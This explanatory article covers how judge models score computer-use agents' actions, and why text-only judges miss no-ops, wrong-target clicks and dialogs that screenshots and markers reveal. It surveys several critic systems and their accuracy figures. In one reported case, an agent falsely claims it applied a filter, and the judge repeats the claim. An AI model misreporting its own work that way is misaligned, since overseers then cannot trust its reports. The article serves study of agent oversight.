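# Why text-only judges of computer-use agents miss what an action did, and how screenshots and screen-parsing tools correct them

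## What a judge of single actions receives and what it must decide

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, as a person would. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing and scrolling. A long task takes dozens of actions, sometimes hundreds, and one wrong click early on can ruin the rest. Developers therefore often use a second model, called a judge, to score what the agent does. Researchers also call it a critic, verifier, evaluator or reward model, depending mostly on what they want the scores for.

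A judge can give one verdict on the whole task or a separate verdict on each action. A judge of a single action has little to check, such as whether a click worked. But many judges never see the screen, so they have to decide from what the agent wrote about the click before making it.

### The agent's loop

*EVIDENT* (2026), a study of how computer-use agents use evidence, describes their work as a repeating cycle of observing the screen, generating an action, executing it, and updating the state. In OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, the model receives a screenshot and returns a list of actions. The developer's own program, the harness, performs them in a browser or virtual machine and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model returns no more actions.

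Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-PRA*, write one turn of the cycle as

S(t+1) = T(S(t), a(t))

where S(t) is the state of the software at step t, a(t) is the agent's action, and T is the transition function, which stands for whatever the software does in response. Nobody has a formula for T on a real phone or desktop. To learn what T returns, one has to perform the action and look.

Even a screenshot shows only part of the environment's state. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions by an agent that cannot see the full state of its surroundings. The model distinguishes observations, such as screenshots, from the state, which also includes files on disk, background tabs and database entries that no window displays.

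The action also has two parts. According to Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, an action typically pairs a stated intent, such as a sentence about clicking the browser's Back button, with a mouse or keyboard event at pixel coordinates. Only the event reaches the software, so the sentence has no effect on T, however reasonable it is.

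### An example: "tap Save"

Take an invented example. An agent has to add a new contact on a phone. It has filled in a name and a number, and it writes: "The form is complete. I will tap Save." It then issues a tap at a pair of coordinates near the top of the screen. Four things can happen:

- The app saves the contact.
- Nothing happens, perhaps because the form was still loading and ignored the tap. An action that changes nothing relevant is a no-op.
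- The coordinates are slightly off and the tap lands on Cancel, right next to Save. This is a wrong-target action.
- The tap lands on Save and the app opens an error dialog, because the phone number is a digit short.

The agent's words are identical in all four cases, which is why those words alone cannot tell a judge which one occurred.

### What the judge has in front of it

Xiong and colleagues define the agent's transcript as a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, (u1, a1, o1, u2, a2, o2, …), where the observations include screenshots. A text-only judge receives no images, so its version of the transcript contains only the written record of the agent's reasoning and actions, plus any text in the observations.

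How much text an action returns depends on the kind of agent. *JudgeMix* (2026) gives the prompt for a step judge whose agent calls software functions and never clicks. The judge receives the agent's instructions, the task, every earlier step with its function calls and their results, and the proposed step with the reasoning behind it. This record is fairly detailed, since a search function, for example, returns its findings as text that the judge can read.

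Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for Claude's mouse and keyboard control, requires an image only in response to a screenshot or zoom request. For a click, the text "OK" is enough. This confirms that the harness issued the click but doesn't show whether any button responded.

A screenshot shows what was on the screen at one moment, such as where Save is, whether the form is still open and whether a dialog covers it. An accessibility tree is a structured text description of the interface that an application exposes to assistive software such as screen readers. *Coati* (2026), a system for mobile agents, combines the two into a list of elements with their text, type, position, supported operations and current state, and also records which app is in front and which field has the input focus. A tree could show that Save is inactive when the screenshot leaves this unclear, but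 the tree may be partial or empty, as *Coati*'s definition allows. On the web, the page's structure does a similar job, and Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* announces a browser tool that lets an agent read this structure alongside the screenshot. A judge that receives a tree but no image is still text-only, though it has much more information than one that receives only the agent's words.

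Using the picture is usually called visual grounding, a term with two senses. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) defines it as the ability to find specific objects or regions in an image from a description in language. For a judge, the term has a broader sense, which is that the verdict must rest on evidence from the screen image. This includes locating the Save button and also noticing an error dialog that no one described in advance.

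### Kinds of verdict

A whole-task verdict covers everything the agent did. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) defines an outcome reward model as a function from the instruction and the full run of screenshots and actions to a single number, 0 for failure or 1 for success. Sometimes an ordinary program can give the verdict without a model. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes how OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, supplies a script for each task that inspects the final state of the virtual machine. A similar script could check a phone's database for the new contact, but it could not identify which one of twenty taps went wrong.

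A step-level verdict concerns one action, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a task. The final result does not determine these scores. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a Youtu-Agent Team test set for judges, contains bad actions from successful runs and good actions from failed ones, because the team regards the correctness of an action as independent of the success of the run.

The timing of the verdict matters at least as much. A pre-execution judge gives its verdict before the harness performs the action. Wu and colleagues' judge works this way. It receives the goal, the history, the current screenshot and the proposed action, and it returns a reason and a Yes or No. S(t+1) does not exist yet, so the judge has to predict it. In the example, a pre-execution judge with a screenshot could notice that the coordinates fall on Cancel, but it could not know that the form will ignore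 the tap. Lee and colleagues still prefer to judge before execution, arguing that many actions in graphical interfaces are irreversible and that correcting them later may be unsafe.

A post-execution judge gives its verdict after the action's result is available. *EchoPath* (2026) gives its step verifier screenshots from before and after the action and asks for one of four statuses: succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. An unchanged screen counts as blocked, as does an error dialog that stops progress. This judge has better evidence about "tap Save" than any pre-execution judge can have, but if the tap hit Cancel and discarded the form, the verdict comes too late to prevent the loss.

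### Three questions about one action

"Was this step correct?" combines at least three questions: whether the action was sensible given the goal and the screen at the time, whether it executed as intended, and whether it advanced the task. The answers differ across the four outcomes of the invented example.

| Outcome of "tap Save" | Sensible? | Executed as intended? | Advanced the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
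| App saves the contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing happens | Yes | No | No |
| Tap lands on Cancel | The intent, yes | No | No, and the form may be gone |
| Error dialog opens | Doubtful, the number was short | The tap reached Save | No |

A text-only judge can assess fairly well whether an action was sensible, but it has much less evidence for the other two questions. The error dialog is a hard case because "as intended" is ambiguous. The tap reached the right button, but the contact is still not in the phone.

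Some systems report the answers separately. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) has the judge return a probability that the action succeeded, a progress score between −1 and 1, and an error type from a list that includes no-op, wrong target and page error. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each action two labels, one for execution (completed, partial, failed or uncertain) and one for contribution, on a scale from milestone to harmful. It separates them because the next screen often shows whether an action worked, while the action's purpose may only become clear several actions later. If the agent saves the contact to the wrong account, for example, the screen right after the tap may look perfect. The final score multiplies the action's own score by the score of the group of actions around it, so a flawless tap (1.0) in a group scored 0.2 receives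 0.2.

Other systems judge only whether a step makes progress. The judge prompt in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) supplies the goal, the action text and the screenshots from before and after, and instructs the judge to decide whether the step helps. *CUARewardBench* counts a step as correct if it raises the probability that the whole task will succeed, and as incorrect if it lowers it. A tap that does nothing leaves that probability unchanged, so it is neither. The annotators called such steps redundant and largely left them out, since they do less harm than wrong actions and are harder to identify reliably. In *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the human labels mark a step as an error only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong result. If the agent notices that its tap on Save did nothing and taps again, the first tap would count as correct.

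These definitions are all defensible, but a judge can do well under one of them and still be poor at spotting no-ops. A figure for step accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used to label the steps.

### What the verdicts are for

The simplest use of step verdicts is evaluation. They let a developer find where a run went wrong, which a single pass or fail for the whole run does not.

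Best-of-N selection uses verdicts while the agent is running. The agent proposes N candidate actions, the judge scores each one, and the harness executes the candidate with the highest score. Xiong and colleagues write this as

a(t) = argmax over the candidates of PRM(goal, current screen, history, candidate)

where argmax means "the candidate that gives the largest value". These are pre-execution verdicts of necessity, since performing one candidate changes the screen on which the others would have acted. Qian describes an optional variant in which a second model predicts the next screen for each candidate and the judge scores the prediction. Selection also has a ceiling. If all N taps would land on Cancel, picking the best of them achieves nothing. Lee and colleagues make this objection to numerical scores in general, and their judge returns a written explanation of the error so that the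 agent can propose something new.

A wrong verdict does the most lasting damage during training. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Most graphical environments reward only the final result, as Shang and colleagues point out, so every action in a failed run is penalised equally, including the good ones. They add a separate reward term for each step, based on the judge's scores. Wan and colleagues use a weaker form by default. They average the step scores of a run, double the average and add it to the score for the whole run, so no single step receives its own credit. With either method, a judge that approves taps that have no effect rewards the agent for them. Developers also use judges to select good recorded runs as examples for imitation, so any errors the judge misses enter the training data.

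### Measuring the judge

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match, is a poor guide when errors are rare, as they usually are in executed runs. For example, only about 500 of the roughly 5,000 step labels that Wan and colleagues collected mark errors.

Suppose two judges review the same 100 steps, 10 of which are errors. Judge A approves every step. Judge B flags 12 steps as errors and is right about 6 of them. An error counts as a "positive" in this example.

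| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged (true positives) | 0 | 6 |
| Correct steps flagged (false positives) | 0 | 6 |
| Errors missed (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct steps approved (true negatives) | 90 | 84 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | undefined | 50% |
| Recall | 0% | 60% |
| F1 | 0% | 55% |

Precision is the share of flagged steps that really are errors, here 6 of 12. Recall is the share of real errors that the judge flags, here 6 of 10. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. An equivalent formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), uses the counts in the table, abbreviated to their initials. It still works for Judge A, whose precision is undefined because it flagged nothing, and gives it an F1 of 0, even though the two judges have the same accuracy.

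F1 depends on which class is treated as positive. If correct steps are the positives, Judge A's F1 becomes 94.7% and Judge B's 94.4%, so the useless judge scores slightly higher. Wan and colleagues treat errors as the positives. *CUARewardBench* treats correct steps as the positives, but compensates by also reporting negative predictive value (the share of rejected steps that were wrong) and specificity (the share of wrong steps that the judge rejected). These are the same as precision and recall on errors, so for Judge B they are again 50% and 60%.

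All of these numbers measure the judge, whereas the task success rate measures the share of whole tasks that the agent completes. Either can change without the other. A judge may correctly reject every tap on Cancel while the agent still fails the task because it cannot find Save. An agent may also succeed more often for reasons largely unrelated to the judge's accuracy, such as getting a second try after a rejected action.

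## How a transcript hides the result of an action

A judge that receives only the agent's sentence about tapping Save has to give the same verdict for all four outcomes of the tap. A more capable judge would have the same problem, because the sentence doesn't show which outcome occurred. The resulting loss of accuracy can be calculated.

### The best accuracy a judge can reach

Let X be everything the judge receives about a step. For a text-only judge, that is the task, the transcript so far and the action itself. Many steps can share the same X and still end differently. Write P(correct | X) for the share of those steps that are correct. If the judge approves them all, it is right in that share of cases. If it rejects them all, it is right in the remaining share, 1 − P(correct | X). The larger of these two numbers is the best it can do for this X, so its best accuracy overall is

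E[max(P(correct | X), 1 − P(correct | X))]

where E means the average over all steps.

In an invented example, 100 "tap Save" steps have identical transcripts. The app saves the contact in 82 of them. In 8 the form ignores the tap, in 4 the tap lands on Cancel, and in 6 an error dialog opens. If a step is correct only when the app saves the contact, P(correct | transcript) is 0.82. A text-only judge can therefore be at most 82% accurate on these steps, which it achieves by approving them all. It catches none of the 18 failures, but its F1 is 90% if correct steps count as the positives.

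A judge that rejected 18 of the 100 steps at random would catch about 3 failures on average but wrongly reject about 15 good steps, and its accuracy would fall to roughly 70%.

Asking for a probability instead of a Yes or No doesn't help either. A perfectly calibrated judge would return 0.82 for each of these steps. That probability is accurate for the group, but it can't be used to rank one tap above another, and in training it would give a tap that did nothing the same reward as a tap that worked. If a developer considers a missed failure more than about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm (82 / 18), the best policy is to reject all 100 steps, including the 82 good ones.

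Real transcripts differ from one another, and sometimes the differences help the judge. Suppose the transcript also records the phone number the agent typed, and in 8 of the 100 steps the number is visibly too short. The app shows an error dialog for 6 of these and accepts the other 2. The judge should now reject those 8 steps and approve the remaining 92, of which 80 are correct. It is right 86 times and catches 6 failures, all of them error dialogs, but it still approves the no-ops and the taps on Cancel.

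If the judge also sees the screen after the tap and never misreads it, it catches 14 failures in all, because the dialog and the form that should have closed are visible. It may still miss the 4 taps on Cancel, since Save and Cancel could both lead back to the same list of contacts, with the new name too far down to appear on the screen.

| What the judge receives | Best accuracy | Failures caught, of 18 |
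|---|---|---|
| The agent's words | 82% | 0 |
| The words and the typed number | 86% | 6 |
| The words, the number and the screen after the tap | 96% | 14 |

These figures are ceilings, and a real judge may fall well below them. The formula applies to images as well as text. A screenshot raises the ceiling only if it differs between outcomes that produce the same text.

The transcript usually includes the tap's coordinates, so it does differ when the tap lands on Cancel. But without the positions of the app's buttons, a judge can't determine whether (905, 88) or (968, 88) is the right place to tap.

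### A screenshot without the change

The 2025 version of *GUI-PRA* addressed a related problem that Qian calls a "lack of UI changing awareness", meaning that process reward models don't keep track of how the interface changes during a task.

The standard judge in *GUI-PRA* receives the current screen but not the next one, which doesn't exist yet when it chooses among the candidate actions. A judge can therefore have a screenshot and still not know what an action changes. In a later version of the paper, Xiong and colleagues describe the weaknesses of standard judges differently, saying that they lack rules for deciding whether an action worked and that a single look at the whole screen leaves small details unclear.

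### Errors that the words conceal

How much a transcript hides depends on the error. The evidence for some errors appears only on the screen, but for others it is also in the transcript, where a judge could find it by reading carefully.

| Error | What the transcript shows | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | A sensible action that the agent issued | The same form, field or page as before |
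| Intent and coordinates differ | The name of the right button and a pair of numbers | A different element at that position, and later its effect |
| Unexpected dialog | The action and the agent's plan | A dialog in front of the app |
| Form filled but not saved | No Save action, or one with no recorded result | A complete form, still open |
| Saving against instructions | A forbidden Save action, or a harmless one that hit Save | A closed form or a saved record |

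A no-op is easy to miss because the written action is often what a competent user would do. Lee and colleagues include two such cases in their catalogue of agent errors. In the first, the agent names the right element but clicks on inactive space beside it. In the second, it types a search term without first putting the cursor in the search field. The second transcript is more misleading because it contains the whole search term, so the field seems to contain it too, although it is empty on the screen.

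Qian describes an agent that intends to press "Order" but gives the wrong coordinates and presses "Share" next to it, which opens a popup. Lee and colleagues argue that critics that rely on the agent's stated intent may approve such a click because the intent is sound.

The popup after "Share" is also an unexpected dialog, but a judge should label it "wrong target", because the agent should close it and aim again. Aiming again would not help if the agent had pressed "Order" and the shop had replied that the item was sold out. A transcript that ends with the click doesn't give a judge enough evidence for either diagnosis. A dialog can also disrupt later actions. In OpenAI's setup, the model can return several actions at once, so a dialog that appears after the first could block or misdirect the others. The transcript would still list them all as planned.

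A form that the agent has filled in but not saved complicates the claim that judges need to see the screen. Xiong and colleagues call one version of this the completion illusion, in which the judge gives a high score because the form looks complete, although the agent never carried out the Save action. The screenshot contributes to the error because every field has the right content and nothing on the screen shows that the save is missing. A text-only judge could notice that the list of actions contains no tap on Save. But if the agent did tap Save and the app ignored it, only the screen shows the failure.

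The instruction "Do NOT hit save" makes this even harder. It comes from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real Android apps, where one task requires the agent to fill in a new contact and leave it as a draft. A complete form that is still open now means success, whereas it would mean failure if the task were to save the contact. Xiong and colleagues write that the judge has to recognise that the agent should stop, even though tapping Save would be the natural next step. A deliberate violation is easy to find in the transcript because the agent writes that it will tap Save. But if the agent writes that it will tap the label field and accidentally taps Save, the transcript suggests that it followed the instruction even though the app saved the contact.

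### Three meanings of "text-based"

Papers use "text-based" for judges whose inputs differ a great deal, so the argument about missing information applies to them to different degrees.

In the plainest sense, a text-only judge receives the task and a record of what the agent wrote and did, but no image or description of the screen. The ceiling in the first row of the invented table applies to this judge, except where its transcript happens to contain clues.

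A second kind of judge receives the content of the screen as text. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares automatic judges of web agents with expert labels and includes two examples. In one, a vision model captions the final screen, and the judge reads the caption along with the agent's thoughts and actions. In the other, a language model compares the accessibility trees from successive steps and describes what changed. The judge reads these descriptions and rates the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success.

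Neither of these judges receives an image, but both may well learn that an error dialog opened. What they miss depends on the description they receive. If the caption reads "a contact form with a name and a number" and omits the greyed-out Save button, the judge again can't distinguish the outcomes that the button would have separated. A caption can't contain more evidence about the outcome than the screenshot the model wrote it from, although a judge may find the words easier to use. An accessibility tree can contain evidence that no screenshot has, and Lù and colleagues give page structure and hidden attributes as examples.

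The third kind of judge has the screenshot but follows the agent's words anyway. Lee and colleagues report that a critic whose training always includes the agent's stated intent learns to rely on it and ignore the image. Such a judge can make the same mistakes as one without an image, even though the evidence in its input X would allow high accuracy. It needs training or a procedure that makes it use the screenshot it has, and adding another would not obviously help.

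The label "text-based" has also caused some confusion in comparisons. Qian applies it to *GUI-PRA* because its verification relies largely on textual reasoning and tool calls. But *GUI-PRA* receives screenshots, and its tools let it crop and enlarge them. If a purely visual judge beats it, this doesn't show that judges with images beat judges without them. Qian also tests a separate text critic, which receives written descriptions of the expected changes. If those descriptions cover only what should happen, they are the same whether or not it happened, so this critic could have less information about the result than a judge that reads an accessibility tree. Comparing a "visual" score with a "text-based" one therefore requires checking what each judge received.

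### How judges accept a wrong account

Lù and colleagues give the most concrete descriptions of these mistakes. In 2025 they collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models. Experts labelled each run, and the researchers examined cases in which a judge built on GPT-4o had disagreed with the experts. They sorted the common mistakes into four types, all of which concern verdicts on whole tasks. They gave examples but did not count how often each type occurs.

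The first type is called grounding mismatch. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row, an energy drink, and wrote that this was the product in the requested position. The judge agreed that the agent had reached the correct page. The agent had clicked the product it meant to click but was wrong about where that product was on the page, so a judge that only checked whether the click hit the named product would have approved it too.

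The second type is misleading agent reasoning. One agent had to filter a list in an office application to include a particular ID. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, although the application had applied no filter. The judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning and marked the task as a success.

A judge can also miss a detail of the instruction. One user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found it, put it in the shopping cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

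In the last type of error, the judge misunderstands what an action does. A user asked for the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent reached a screen that showed the answer, then used the action that reports a task as impossible. The judge correctly noted that the travel time was in the screenshot it had, but still approved the run.

Only the energy drink example is a clear case of missing information. Lù and colleagues attribute this type of error to judges without screenshots, and seeing the page would have given the judge the right answer. The judges in the cereal and driving examples could have reached the right verdict from the text, because the first transcript contained no purchase and the second contained the wrong final action. The failed filter is an intermediate case. The earlier attempts gave the judge reason to doubt the last one, but only the page showed whether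 it had worked.

Lù and colleagues interpret all four examples as cases where judges miss fine details and readily agree with the agent's reasoning even when it is wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may be harder to mislead. The examples are better evidence that these errors exist than of how common they are today.

### What later steps reveal

In the invented calculation, the transcript ended at the tap, but in practice the agent usually continues. It receives a new screenshot even if the judge does not, and its next thought may be "The form is still open, so I will tap Save again." A text-only judge that also reads this thought learns that the first tap failed. This extra evidence could raise the best possible accuracy a lot and cannot lower it, because an ideal judge could ignore the evidence.

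In the example of the 100 taps, the agent might notice 6 of the 8 no-ops, 5 of the 6 dialogs and 1 of the 4 taps on Cancel, and never report a failure that didn't happen. If so, a text-only judge could identify 12 of the 18 failures from the next line of the transcript. Its best possible accuracy would rise from 82% to 94%, nearly as high as with the screenshot after the tap.

Repetition can reveal a failure even when the agent never mentions it. In one run that Xiong and colleagues examined, an agent that was supposed to take a photo kept opening Google Lens by mistake and returning to the home screen. Any one step might look reasonable, but a judge that reads ten of them can see the problem. Lù and colleagues asked judges to detect such loops, and a judge with no view of the page found more of them than the same judge with a screenshot of the final page.

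So a transcript can sometimes reveal what an action did, through the text that comes later. But that text is second-hand evidence, because the judge learns about the screen from an agent that may have misread it. The failures that remain hidden are the ones the agent overlooked, which in the example are the other 6. An independent judge would be most useful for these, since the agent is already going to deal with the rest.

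This also affects the score. Under labels like those of Wan and colleagues, a failed action is not an error if the agent notices and repairs it before it does any harm. If the agent repairs all 12 of the failures it notices, the only errors left are the 6 it missed, provided that they damage the result. The text-only judge catches none of these 6, because the later steps reveal only the failures that were repaired. When an agent wrongly reports success, as in the filter example, later text can even hide a failure that earlier text had revealed.

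A text-only judge loses the most information when it has to decide immediately. In best-of-N selection, or when the judge has to stop a harmful click, there is no later text to read because the action hasn't happened yet. A judge that labels finished runs for training loses less because it can read the whole transcript, but it can still miss the result of the last action. If an agent taps Save, writes "The contact has been saved" and stops, there are no later steps to show if the save failed. Many tasks end this way, with a tap on Save, Send or Submit.

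## Showing the judge the current screen before the action is executed

Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, can't be undone, so Lee and colleagues want a verdict before the harness performs them. Best-of-N selection also needs verdicts before execution. So do some forms of training, in which a judge scores large numbers of actions that won't be executed because running them all would be too slow.

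A judge that rules before the action is executed can see only the current screen, which shows what the action will hit but not what will happen next. In the invented example of 100 "tap Save" steps, a judge that read the agent's words and the typed phone number could be at most 86% accurate. If it also gets the screenshot from just before the tap, and never misreads it, it can compare the tap's coordinates with the positions of the buttons. It then rejects the 4 taps on Cancel as well as the 8 steps with a short number, so it is right 90 times and catches 10 of the 18 failures. It still accepts the 8 no-ops, unless a spinner or a greyed-out button shows that the form isn't ready. The screenshot from after the tap revealed the no-ops but not necessarily the taps on Cancel.

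### A marker at the proposed coordinates

To catch a tap on Cancel, the judge has to work out which part of the image a pair of numbers refers to. Lee and colleagues found that vision-language models struggle with this on crowded screens. Their system, HiViG, therefore draws the position on the screenshot. The check has five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the system draws a red X or a blue arrow at its coordinates.
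2. The critic names the text or icon directly under the centre of the marker, then the elements next to it, and concludes which element the action would hit.
3. It compares that element with the one the agent said it was targeting.
4. It predicts how the interface will change if the harness performs the action.
5. It compares the predicted change with the user's instruction and grades the action "Good" or "Bad". If the grade is "Bad", it also selects one of 12 error types and explains the problem.

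If the agent means to tap Save but the tap would land on Cancel, the critic should report that the X is on Cancel, predict that the form will close without saving, and choose the error type for an action that contradicts its stated intent. The agent would then receive the critic's explanation and propose another action. In the experiments, the agent could propose two actions per step, but the critic judged only the first. The harness performed the revised action without another check, which is a weakness if that action deletes a file.

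Typing and key presses have no coordinates, so they get no marker. For these actions the critic receives a clean screenshot and has to judge from the whole screen, for example by checking whether the cursor is in the search field.

HiViG also uses the critic to keep a short summary of what the agent has achieved so far. At the start of each step, the critic compares the last two screenshots and updates the summary, which the agent reads before it proposes its next action.

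### Training data and masked intent

The critic is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, that Lee and colleagues trained on 52,000 examples. They used 20,000 to train it to keep the summary and 32,000 to train it to judge actions. The examples come from recorded runs on websites, phones and desktops, and a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, annotated them.

Half of the 32,000 examples contain the action from the original recording. For these, the annotator received the screenshots from before and after the action and described what had changed. For the other half, the annotator altered a correct action to introduce one of the 12 errors, for instance by moving a click to the empty space beside a button. Given the marked screenshot and the consequence, it then wrote the reasoning that the critic should learn. When Lee and colleagues made the annotator guess the consequences instead,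 the agent's success rate on a set of web tasks fell from 25.3% to 20.8%.

Only the original actions were executed, so the annotator received a predefined outcome for each altered one, such as no change after a click on empty space. That's a safe assumption for empty space, but a click on the wrong button can do many different things. The labels are also noisy. When three of the researchers tried to pick the original action in each of 50 pairs, their majority choice matched the label only 72.3% of the time. It matched the choice of the model that filtered the examples 76.6% of the time.

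Lee and colleagues masked the agent's stated intent in 30% of the samples, so that the critic couldn't rely on it and had to look at what was under the marker. They kept the intent in the other 70% because the critic will receive it in actual use, and they suspect that too much masking would make the training data too different from real inputs.

### What the ablations show

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Lee and colleagues ran their ablation with Qwen3-VL-32B as the agent on two benchmarks, WebArenaLite-v2 (154 web tasks) and AndroidLab (138 phone tasks). They report task success rates, which measure the critic's verdicts only indirectly.

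| Training of the critic | WebArenaLite-v2 | AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, 30% of intents masked | 25.3% | 51.5% |
| No marker, 30% masked | 20.8% | 46.4% |
| Marker, no masking | 25.3% | 47.1% |
| Marker, 50% masked | 26.0% | 49.3% |

HiViG completes seven fewer tasks on each benchmark without the marker. Removing the masking instead lowers the count by six on AndroidLab and doesn't change it on the web. These differences are small, and each comes from a single run, which can be misleading. One rival judge in the same paper reached 11.7% on the web tasks in the main comparison but averaged 16.5% over three later runs. That 4.8-point gap is slightly larger than the 4.5 points HiViG loses on the same tasks without the marker. The complete HiViG system varied much less when Lee and colleagues repeated it, and removing the marker lowered scores on both benchmarks, so the marker probably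 helps. The evidence for masking is weaker because it is a difference of six tasks, on the phone benchmark only.

Another ablation separates the visual check from the summary of past progress, again on the web tasks.

| Parts in use | Qwen3-VL-32B as agent | Gemini-3-Flash as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.5% | 30.0% |
| Visual check | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| Summary | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 25.3% | 45.5% |

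The visual check alone adds 7.9 points for Qwen3-VL, but only 1.9 points, or three tasks, when the summary is already present. For Gemini, the gain shrinks from 5.1 points to 2.6. The two parts seem to prevent some of the same failures. If an agent keeps clicking beside a button, the check can reject the next attempt, and the agent can learn from the summary that the last click did nothing. But the Qwen3-VL agent also solved seven tasks with the check alone that it failed with the summary alone, and nine the other way around.

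A second attempt after a rejection doesn't by itself explain the gain from the visual check. When Lee and colleagues used the untrained 8B model as the critic, with a general prompt and the same limit of two proposals, the agent solved only 12.3% of the web tasks. But the untrained critic had neither the marker nor the training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

### How often the critic's verdicts are right

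The direct evidence, reported in an appendix, is the HiViG critic's 59.3% accuracy on OS-Critic Bench, a test set of proposed actions with human labels. The critic rejected 1.9% of the correct actions, and 89.7% of its rejections were justified. These three figures imply that it rejected only about 18% of the flawed actions.

Lee and colleagues describe the critic as a conservative filter that rarely disturbs an agent that is on the right track, and they point out that it was not trained on data from this benchmark's sources. Such a filter can raise task success because it does little harm when the agent is right and sometimes helps when it is wrong. But it approves four out of five flawed actions, so it offers little protection against errors such as a mistaken deletion, which were the original reason for judging actions before they are executed.

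The critic misses some errors that depend on fine visual detail. In one run, the user wanted a red circle in Windows Paint, but the agent chose dark red and the critic didn't notice. The marker shows exactly where the click will land, but the critic still has to recognise what is at that spot.

### Marked screenshots as a training signal

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also marks the target on the screenshot, but uses the verdicts to train the agent. The agent first works on live websites, and the system saves the situations it encounters. The agent then proposes several new actions for each one. These actions are not executed, so the judge has to score them from the marked screenshot, the task and the history.

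The judge in this system is an ordinary vision-language model with a detailed prompt and no special training. It must reject an action that targets the wrong element, relies on something the screen doesn't show, repeats an earlier step or fails to advance the task. It must also predict the action's result before deciding, and reject the action if it can find a strictly better alternative, even if the original would work.

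Training then gives each approved action a reward of 1 and each rejected action a reward of 0, and an action's advantage depends on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose the agent proposes four taps, of which two would hit Save, one would hit Cancel and one would hit empty space. If the judge gets all four right, the average is 0.5, so the taps on Save score 0.5 above it and the others 0.5 below. If the judge approves everything, every tap has an advantage of zero and the agent learns nothing. If the judge makes one mistake and approves the tap on Cancel, that tap gets the same positive advantage as the taps on Save.

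He and colleagues argue that training tolerates wrong verdicts better than best-of-N selection does, because training combines verdicts on many actions, while in best-of-N selection a single wrong preference determines what the agent does. This argument holds for random errors, but not when the judge keeps misreading the same kind of button, because training then keeps rewarding the same wrong action.

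The test of these rewards used WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, with a 4B version of Qwen3-VL as the agent. The agent's success rate was 27.5% before training. Training that rewarded only actions matching those from successful runs raised it to 34.7%. Training on the same saved situations with rewards from a judge instead raised it to 36.6% when the judge was built on the 4B model and 36.8% when it was built on GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini judge was much stricter, approving about half of the actions, while the 4B judge approved more than 70%.

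The full method reached 42.4%. More accurate verdicts may not be the only reason for the gain, because the method could also learn from failed runs, where there is no correct action to match. GPT-5 determined which tasks counted as successes. He and colleagues did not test the judge without the marks or compare its verdicts with human labels, so their results show that the rewards are useful but not how much the marks contribute.

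### Two critics trained on different errors

GUI-Critic-R1, a 2025 model by Wanyan and colleagues, gives written feedback on phone actions before the harness performs them. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which an agent wrote that it would click the Sales menu but gave coordinates on the neighboring Catalog icon. They say GUI-Critic-R1 approved the click because it relied on the stated intent and didn't explicitly check the position.

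Wu and colleagues also point to the limitation that GUI-Critic-R1 learned only from phone data. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With Qwen3-VL as the agent, the critic raised success by 5.1 points on AndroidLab but by only 0.6 on the web tasks, and lowered it by 1.3 points on a set of Windows tasks.

Wu and colleagues trained their own model, OS-Oracle-7B, for phones, websites and desktops. They collected about 160,000 correct actions from existing recordings and used rules to create about 150,000 errors of four kinds:

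- **Failed operations.** The agent types before it clicks the field, repeats a click that has already worked, or scrolls when the page can't move any further.
- **Poor recovery.** The agent is on an unexpected screen and does something other than go back. The rules count every action except "back" as wrong here.
- **Bad timing at the end.** The agent stops too early or continues after the task is finished.
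- **Wrong element.** The agent performs the right kind of action on another element. A program finds the interactive elements on the screen and picks at most one from each quarter of it.

The failed operations are examples of no-ops that a judge could foresee. The current screenshot may show an unfocused field or the end of a page, and the history can show that the agent has already clicked a button. None of these rules covers a form that looks ready but does not respond to the tap. The wrong elements are also spread over the whole screen, whereas the altered actions for HiViG include clicks that miss a button by a few pixels.

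GPT-4o wrote a reason for each label, and Wu and colleagues discarded the examples where it disagreed with the label. After training on the rest, the model sometimes gave reasons in favour of an action and then rejected it. The researchers then added a round of reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between the reasons and the verdict, measured partly by counting words such as "valid" and "incorrect". This training makes the explanations more coherent, but the reasons and verdict can still agree when the critic has misidentified the button. When the finished model checked the actions of the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the agent's success rate on OSWorld rose from 29.2% to 31.0%.

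| Critic | Evidence about the target | Training |
|---|---|---|
| HiViG critic | Current screenshot with a marker | 32,000 correct and altered actions, plus 20,000 examples of summaries |
| PRO-CUA's judge | Current screenshot with marks | A prompt, no special training |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | No explicit check of the position, according to Lee and colleagues | Phone data |
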